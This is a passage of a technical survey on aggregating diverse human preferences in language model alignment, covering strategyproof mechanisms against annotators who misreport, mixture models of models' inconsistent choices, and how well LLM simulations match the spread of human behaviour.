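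Suppose group 1 values model X at 6 and model Y at 2, while group 2 values X at 3 and Y at 5. The provider picks X, which has the higher total. Without group 1 it would have picked Y, so group 1 pays 2, the amount group 2 loses by getting X instead of Y. Group 2 could get Y by claiming that X is worth nothing to it. Without payments, group 2 would gain 2 from this lie. With payments, it would owe the 4 that group 1 loses, leaving it with a net value of 1 instead of the 3 it gets by reporting honestly.

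Sun and colleagues tested this with Llama-2-7B and two simulated groups, for example one that valued harmlessness and one that valued humour. A group could inflate its size or report a reward that moved away from the other group's. Both lies produced a model that suited the group better, and the payment cancelled the gain in every case. The theory already implies that the payment would do this, so the experiment is mainly useful as evidence that simple lies can benefit a group on a real model. However, the provider chose the best model from a fixed set made by merging two trained models, rather than training a new one for each report.

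Calculating the payments exactly takes one additional training run per group. The provider can save time by reusing checkpoints from the main run, but this weakens the guarantee. Stopping the additional runs early also saves time and preserves the guarantee, but it can make some payments negative. The scheme doesn't work for maximin or the Nash product, because their objectives are not sums over groups. VCG payments are also vulnerable to collusion. If two groups both want Y and each claims to value it at 100, Y would still win if either group were absent, so neither pays anything.

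Park and colleagues also design a mechanism for annotators who misreport. Each annotator gives probabilities instead of a single choice, such as 70% for one response and 30% for the other. Simple averaging would reward exaggeration here too. If the only other annotator reports 50%, someone who believes 70% can bring the average to 70% by reporting 90%. Their mechanism makes honest reporting each annotator's best strategy, and it combines the reports using a rule that maximises a welfare function.

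### Rewarding accurate predictions

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, class the mechanism by Park and colleagues with payment schemes, which they say involve complicated billing. Their own method pays annotators in influence. In each of $T$ rounds, annotators report how likely one response is to be preferred to another. The developer trains on the weighted average, releases the model and learns from customers which response was really better. Each annotator's weight is then multiplied by

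$$1-\eta\times(\text{average squared error of that annotator's reports}).$$

Honesty is optimal because people minimise their expected squared error by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes 70% expects an error of 0.21 if they report 70% and 0.30 if they report 100%. Hao and Duan prove that the total error over $T$ rounds exceeds that of the best single annotator by an amount of order $\sqrt T$, so the average excess per round shrinks to zero. The average excess need not shrink with equal weights or the median.

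This result depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that each comparison has a correct answer that customers eventually reveal. The method therefore treats disagreement as error, and an annotator who accurately reports a minority's taste would look inaccurate and lose weight. The second is that annotators want influence regardless of what the model does. Hao and Duan find the median open to manipulation because their annotators want their own report to be the median, while the users in the word-count example want a median close to their ideal. The simulation generated both the annotators' preferences and the correct answers at random, so it gives no evidence about how people behave.

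*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to other, older payment schemes, such as the Bayesian truth serum, that can reward honest reports of subjective judgements even when there is no correct answer to check them against.

### Alignment as a choice among impacts

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, set aside the problem of estimating preferences and ask which rules are strategyproof once users report their weights directly. They consider a model that chooses between two responses. Let $\alpha_z$ be the difference between the features of the two responses in choice $z$, and let $\theta$ be the model's own weights. The model's *impact* is

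$$\psi(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\alpha_z\big(\sigma(\alpha_z\cdot\theta)-\tfrac12\big)\Big],$$

which measures how much more of each feature users get than they would from a coin flip. A user with weights $\theta_n$ gains $\theta_n\cdot\psi$ on average. This is linear social choice, the setting in which Ge and colleagues studied unanimity, with impacts as the candidates. The possible impacts form a convex shape with flat sides, so finding the one with the highest average utility is a linear problem.

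Suppose half of all choices are between a formal and an informal answer and half between a long and a short one, with a feature difference of 1 each time. User A gives formality a weight of 3 and length a weight of 1. User B's weights are −1 and 1. The possible impacts form a square, with each coordinate between −0.25 and 0.25:

| Rule | Impact on formality, length | A's gain | B's gain | Average |
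|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average, honest reports | 0.25, 0.25 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Highest average, B claims −5 on formality | −0.25, 0.25 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Random dictatorship | 0, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Random dictatorship, which follows the preferences of one randomly chosen user, is strategyproof here because only the direction of each user's preference matters. B cannot gain by claiming −5, and nobody can gain by reversing a preference.

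Wojtowicz and colleagues prove the same for a wider family of rules that settle each choice by a vote, as long as an extra vote for a response never makes that response less likely. Random dictatorship is the member of this family in which a response's probability equals its share of the vote. It is their main example partly because a single model can match, exactly or as closely as desired, the average gain that random dictatorship gives each user, so the developer need not store a model for each person. Gibbard's theorem leaves few strategyproof rules besides random dictatorship, but it assumes that users can have any preferences. Linear utilities are more restricted and allow more strategyproof rules. Nobody has yet fully described the rules they allow.

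In the worst case, random dictatorship achieves almost none of the best possible average gain, because a few users feel strongly about something and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite. Wojtowicz and colleagues measured how much of that gain was lost on four sets of real choices, and found losses of 16% for allocating kidneys, 26% for chatbot responses, 31% for distributing donated food and 42% for trolley problems. The loss was larger where majorities were narrower. The chatbot data came from 2,387 annotators in the Community Alignment dataset, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected. When users' choices contained little noise, random dictatorship also gave them more equal gains than ordinary reward training or maximising the average did.

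These losses depend on utilities that the researchers estimated from users' choices, and this method makes users who choose consistently appear to care more. The comparison also omits majority voting on each choice, which belongs to the same family of strategyproof methods. Majority voting would do at least as well as random dictatorship whenever the majority prefers the response with the higher average utility.

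The framework also describes ordinary reward training. If training and deployment involve the same mix of choices, the trained model gives each user the same average gain as copying a randomly chosen user's answer to each question. This is strategyproof when answers are noise-free, but when they are noisy, a user always gains by answering more consistently. Kleine Buening and colleagues likewise found that users can manipulate existing methods.

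The noise-free result is consistent with the colour example, where people with fixed preferences gained by burying red, because the model uses the scores differently in each case. Wojtowicz and colleagues consider a model that picks between two given responses with the probabilities that the scores predict. A chatbot can write any response, and after strong optimisation it nearly always gives the highest-scoring one, so users can gain by burying a rival.

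### How realistic manipulation is

None of these papers documents a real case of users misreporting their preferences to change a language model. Hao and Duan cite examples from other settings: weather forecasters who exaggerate the chance of rain and people who give extreme scores in rating systems. How likely users are to misreport depends on whether they care about the finished model, can influence it noticeably and know enough to choose a lie that helps them.

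Paid annotators probably have the weakest motive to report strategically. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) observes that in some projects they are meant to extend the designers' preferences to new cases, so their own wishes are irrelevant. They have more reason to work quickly than to steer the model. The inconsistent ratings described in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* look like carelessness or a lack of opinion, not strategy. An annotator with a political aim would probably answer very consistently and so pass a filter that removes inconsistent annotators.

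Organised groups are a more serious concern. A few hospitals that share a model would each have real influence, a stake in the result and some idea of what the others want. Campaigners could also coordinate their answers on a public feedback platform. Strategyproofness protects against one user acting alone but does not stop someone from opening ten accounts. Under random dictatorship, that person would have ten chances of selection instead of one. Checking identities may therefore matter more than the choice of voting rule.

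Ordinary product feedback lies in between. One user among millions has almost no effect on a shared model and little idea which lie would help, but anyone can take part. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes filtering and weighting unvetted users' choices, using known differences in performance between models to judge their quality. This should catch random clicking, but it may also penalise people with unusual tastes. Users have much less reason to lie if their feedback changes only their own model, but if the system pulls each person's estimate towards the average, they could still exaggerate to offset the pull.

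Developers could measure the risk before they release a model by searching for the false report that would benefit a given user most. Researchers who train neural networks to run auctions already do this. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* warns that a weak search can miss that report and make a system look safer than it is.

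## Varied behaviour within a single model

The methods covered so far start from differences between users. But a finished model can also answer the same question differently from one run to the next, and this variation may be unrelated to what users want. Chawla and colleagues ask whether a model's inconsistent choices resemble those of a divided electorate.

### Testing for a single ranking

Seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, chose between pairs of items in four tasks. Each task had 50 items, giving 1,225 pairs. Two tasks had correct answers. One asked which of two US cities has the larger population, and the other asked which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life. The third task asked which of two jokes is funnier. The fourth used dilemmas from Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars, and asked which of two people the car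 should sacrifice. Language models often favour an option because of its position or label, so the researchers showed each pair in both orders, with four prompt wordings and random letters as labels, and sampled answers to each version repeatedly.

The usual explanation for inconsistent choices is that the model has one ranking and makes random errors. If the errors are independent and of the same kind for every item, the choices must satisfy *strong stochastic transitivity*. This means that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A beats C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. A model that switches between rankings can break this rule. Suppose it follows the ranking A, B, C 60% of the time and C, A, B 40% of the time. A then beats B every time, and B beats C 60% of the time. Under the rule, A should beat C every time, but it beats C only 60%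 of the time.

Chawla and colleagues found that the average shortfall from this rule over all triples of items was larger than sampling error alone would produce for nearly every model and task, even when they analysed each wording and order separately. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

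With wording and order fixed, the typical excess shortfall on Moral Machine ranged from 2.6 to 9.2 percentage points. For Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, it was only 0.02 points, which is statistically detectable but too small to matter in practice.

### A mixture of rankings

To explain the inconsistency, Chawla and colleagues fitted a *mixture Bradley–Terry model*. It treats each choice as if the language model first picked one of several rankings, the *components*, with probabilities $w_k$. It then either flips a coin, with probability $q_k$, or follows the Bradley–Terry model with that component's scores $\theta_k$:

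$$P(i\succ j)=\sum_k w_k\Big[\tfrac{q_k}{2}+(1-q_k)\,\sigma(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})\Big].$$

The coin flip allows for cases in which a model declines to judge and says it will pick at random. The fit allows up to five components and summarises their weights as an effective number, $\exp(-\sum_k w_k\ln w_k)$. This equals 1 if one component has all the weight and 5 if five components share it equally. Fits marked with an asterisk did not converge reliably:

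| Model | Moral Machine | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |

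The researchers also held back all the comparisons for a fifth of the pairs at a time and tried to predict them. In most cases, the mixture did at least as well as a single ranking, with or without coin flips. It improved predictions most on Moral Machine and half-lives.

People's choices in Moral Machine gave an effective number of 2.57, with three components of 59%, 26% and 15%. Choices in the largest component protect children and pregnant women and sacrifice executives and criminals. Those in the second protect doctors and executives over children and pregnant women. These percentages are shares of comparisons, not of people. The fit pools everyone's choices, so one person's answers could contribute to more than one component, and some of the variation may be noise within a person.

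Gemma 4 31B had a single component, which resembled the largest human one (their rankings correlated at 0.68). Chawla and colleagues call this a success for alignment. A majority rule would also produce this result, since the model's choices don't reflect the view behind the 26%.

An average can also mislead when comparing two models. Qwen 3.6 35B and GPT-OSS 20B had similar overall rankings on Moral Machine, although some of their components disagreed. DeepSeek-R1 14B and GPT-OSS 20B differed overall but shared some components.

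### Confusion on factual questions

A model can have several components without having several systems of values. Four of the seven models had more than two effective components even when comparing city populations, a question that doesn't involve values. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver, the 19th-largest US city, third in two components with a combined weight of 41%, and 41st in its main component. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to persistent confusion about particular items. For the moral questions, they suggest something close to several systems of values, describing a model as a "parliament of thoughts" that it may have absorbed from the many people who wrote its training text and from annotators who disagreed.

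A single component doesn't prove knowledge either. For half-lives, they suggest that models with partial knowledge may get the ranking wrong in several ways, while models with none may give a single uninformative ranking.

The number of components does not fully explain the inconsistency either. Gemma 4 31B violated transitivity on Moral Machine 3.3 percentage points more often than expected, despite having one component. OLMo 3 7B, also with one component, had the largest reported excess on half-lives. A model could produce cycles without switching between rankings if it compared some people by age and others by profession. Chawla and colleagues mention this kind of explanation but concentrate on mixtures.

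They acknowledge that errors correlated across items can look like several components, and that they have no evidence for the components beyond the choices themselves. Reading the models' written reasoning or examining their internal activity might provide some. In tests on artificial data, the method recovered up to four components well but did worse with five, so the values of 4.89 and 4.86 are best read as "many".

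The method also uses only how often each item beats each other item. Populations with quite different favourites can produce identical win rates, as in the earlier example of six language models. The same is true of rankings within a model, so the components depend partly on the assumptions used to fit them.

### Matching the average without the spread

Researchers who use language models in place of human participants have collected much evidence on how the models' variation compares with people's. In the beauty contest game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the closest guess to two thirds of the average wins. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, describe an experiment in which GPT-4's guesses peaked at the same numbers as people's (33, 50 and 66) but fell elsewhere much less often. They also reviewed 21 simulation studies. All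 14 that had human data compared averages, but only nine compared variation, and seven of those found less of it in the models.

A common way of scoring such simulations rewards this lack of variety. The test draws one answer from the model and one from a person, and the model wins if its answer is the more common one among people. Suppose 50% of people answer A, 30% B and 20% C. A model that always answers A wins 50% of the time, while a second person drawn at random would win only 31% of the time. The model therefore scores higher than a real person would, although it never answers B or C, as half of people do.

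*Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) used this test alongside measures of the whole distribution. In one task, each model answered two questions about household spending as 1,000 different people, using the age, income and other characteristics of real survey participants. An even spread over the seven possible answers would have matched the real distribution better than all but two of the language models did. In another task, people applying for a call-centre job chose between a standard and a flexible arrangement at various wages. Their choices shifted gradually as the wage gap changed, while the language models switched abruptly from one job to the other. Decision models, which output a probability for each option instead of text, came closer to the human distributions.

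### Races between AI companies

A model can match the average of human behaviour but not its spread, or the reverse. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares nine models with 341 people in a game about competing AI companies. In each round, both players choose safe or unsafe development, and the unsafe choice brings faster progress and a higher immediate payoff. The game ends at an unpredictable point after at least five rounds, and whoever is ahead wins a large prize. But the more often the winner has chosen unsafe development, the greater their risk of losing everything. The maximum risk is 10%, 60% or 90% in the three versions of the game.

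The researchers grouped people's sequences of play into four patterns and assigned each model's sequences to the nearest. The table gives the shares for people and three of the models, with the rate of unsafe choices in the first five rounds:

| Player | Unsafe choices | Cautious start | Aggressive start | Catching up | Persistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | 39.0% | 49.9% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
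| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 51.7% | 33.3% | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 99.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5-nano followed one pattern in nearly every game but was much more cautious than people on average. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average and showed all four patterns, so it looks the most human on this table. However, a second analysis, which searched for common sequences without defining them in advance, could not group 52% of GPT-5.4-nano's sequences, compared with about 16% of people's. The model's average seems to come from diffuse behaviour rather than from a human mixture of strategies. In this study, no model matched the human average while following a single pattern, though the beauty contest comes close to that case.

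Claude Opus 5 chose unsafe development almost every time when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. Its split between two patterns therefore reflects a nearly fixed response to each version of the game, and is weak evidence of how much its behaviour would vary if it played the same version repeatedly.

The four patterns overlap considerably, and Pham and colleagues treat them as exploratory. They also doubt that models always understand the game. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-7B recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the game state correctly only 22% of the time. Some of the variation in play could result from confusion, as with city populations.

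### Adding randomness or adding players

A developer can make a model's answers more varied by raising its *temperature*, a setting that makes less likely words more common. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tried this with Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes. In the beauty contest game, each model mostly guessed one or two numbers. People's guesses formed several clusters, probably because people think different numbers of steps ahead. A higher temperature generally widened the spread around a model's usual answer without creating the other clusters, but the largest model answered 44.44 at every temperature.

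Combining models with different settings raised a measure of relative spread from 0.109 for a single configuration to 0.179, compared with 0.200 for people. This partly supports using an ensemble, but a similar amount of spread does not show that the ensemble contains the same views as the population.

*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) found that people changed their choices much less often than models did, but differed more from one another. In the game it studied, players choose numbers that must add up to a hidden target. After each round, the group learns whether its total was too high or too low, and in some games by how much. In large groups that received the exact error, 19% of people kept the same number for the whole game and left the adjustments to others. No model did this in any condition.

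The earlier formula for users' answers separates these two kinds of variation. In this game, people differed more from one another than models did, while each model player's own answers were noisier. This is a problem for experiments that use language models as simulated users, including several described in earlier sections, because simulated users may disagree more neatly than real users do or change their answers in ways that real users would not.

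### Turning disagreement into random output

Maximal lotteries and sampled ensembles create within-model variance by design. Suppose 60% of users always prefer answer A and 40% always prefer B, so that preferences vary only between users. A proportional policy that has no information about who is asking gives every user A 60% of the time, which turns all of that variation between users into variation within the model.

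The earlier formula for the variance of users' answers also applies to the model's output. Variation between runs for the same user replaces within-user noise, and variation in how the model treats different users replaces between-user heterogeneity. Under the proportional policy, the variance between runs is 0.24 and the variance between users is zero. The users' own preferences have the opposite split, with all 0.24 between users. Personalisation moves the model's variation back to differences between users.

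*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) uses survey data to train a model's output to match a distribution of human values, which it reports few researchers do. Simply telling a model to answer A 60% of the time is unlikely to work. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) asked six models to choose between two letters with stated probabilities from 1% to 99%. None did so reliably without help, and showing them their previous choices did not solve the problem. Giving them access to a random number generator improved the results sharply. A developer who wants a lottery should therefore train the probabilities into the policy, as in the experiment with favourite colours, or make the draw outside the model.

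Even a perfect lottery represents users only on average. Chawla and colleagues point out that each user receives one sampled response, which can differ meaningfully from the model's overall ranking. Someone who prefers B and receives A cannot tell whether the model gives B to 40% of people or to nobody. Only someone who collects many answers, usually the developer, can see the shares. If users need to know that people disagree, the answer has to include that information.

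Wu and Bodhwani note that a model's varied answers may reflect either real disagreement among people or uncertainty that matches no human view, and that a concentrated distribution may be right when people agree. A model that always answers A could serve a population that unanimously prefers A, or it could overrule 40% of a divided one.

### Telling the cases apart

Three measurements separate most of the possibilities. The table shows what they would find for the same population, 60% of whom prefer A:

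| What the model does | Share of answers that are A | Chance that the same user gets a different answer next time | Users who get the answer they prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives A | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Flips a fair coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Gives A with probability 60% | 60% | 48% | 52% |
| Responds to wording that is unrelated to preference | 60% | 0% | 52% |
| Gives each user the answer they prefer | 60% | 0% | 100% |

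The first measurement compares the model's shares with users' shares on the same question. It exposes the model that always gives A, but the models in the last three rows all pass. It also needs enough runs, because with 100 answers a fair coin and a 60% lottery differ by only about two standard errors. On questions with several possible answers, the developer should compare the whole distribution, since checking only the most common answer would favour a model that always gives that answer.

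Repeating a prompt shows whether the variation comes from the model or from the way people ask. The wording, order and settings must stay fixed, and each run should start a new conversation. Changing the wording and order separately then shows how much each matters. Foster shows how averages can mislead. In one version of a game where players should be unpredictable, Gemma 4 31B chose whichever action came first in all 1,440 replies. Because each action came first half the time, the overall split was exactly even, although the model never varied its answer to a given prompt.

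Some variation that survives these tests will still come from confusion. A developer can check for this by asking the model comparable questions with known answers, as Chawla and colleagues did. If the model's answers vary as much on city populations as on moral dilemmas, the variation on the dilemmas is weak evidence of plural values.

The last column requires information about individual users. The developer records what each user prefers, ideally more than once to allow for noise, and checks whether the model's answers change to match. Group averages are a weaker substitute, since a model can suit a group on average and still give its members answers they don't want.

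Matching individuals can conflict with matching the population. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports that such changes can worsen the fit to the overall distribution. In the table, always giving A suits more users than the 60% lottery does but gets the population's shares wrong. Better information about each user reduces this conflict. Until the developer has it, the choice between always giving A and using the lottery depends on whether the model should suit the person asking or represent the public.
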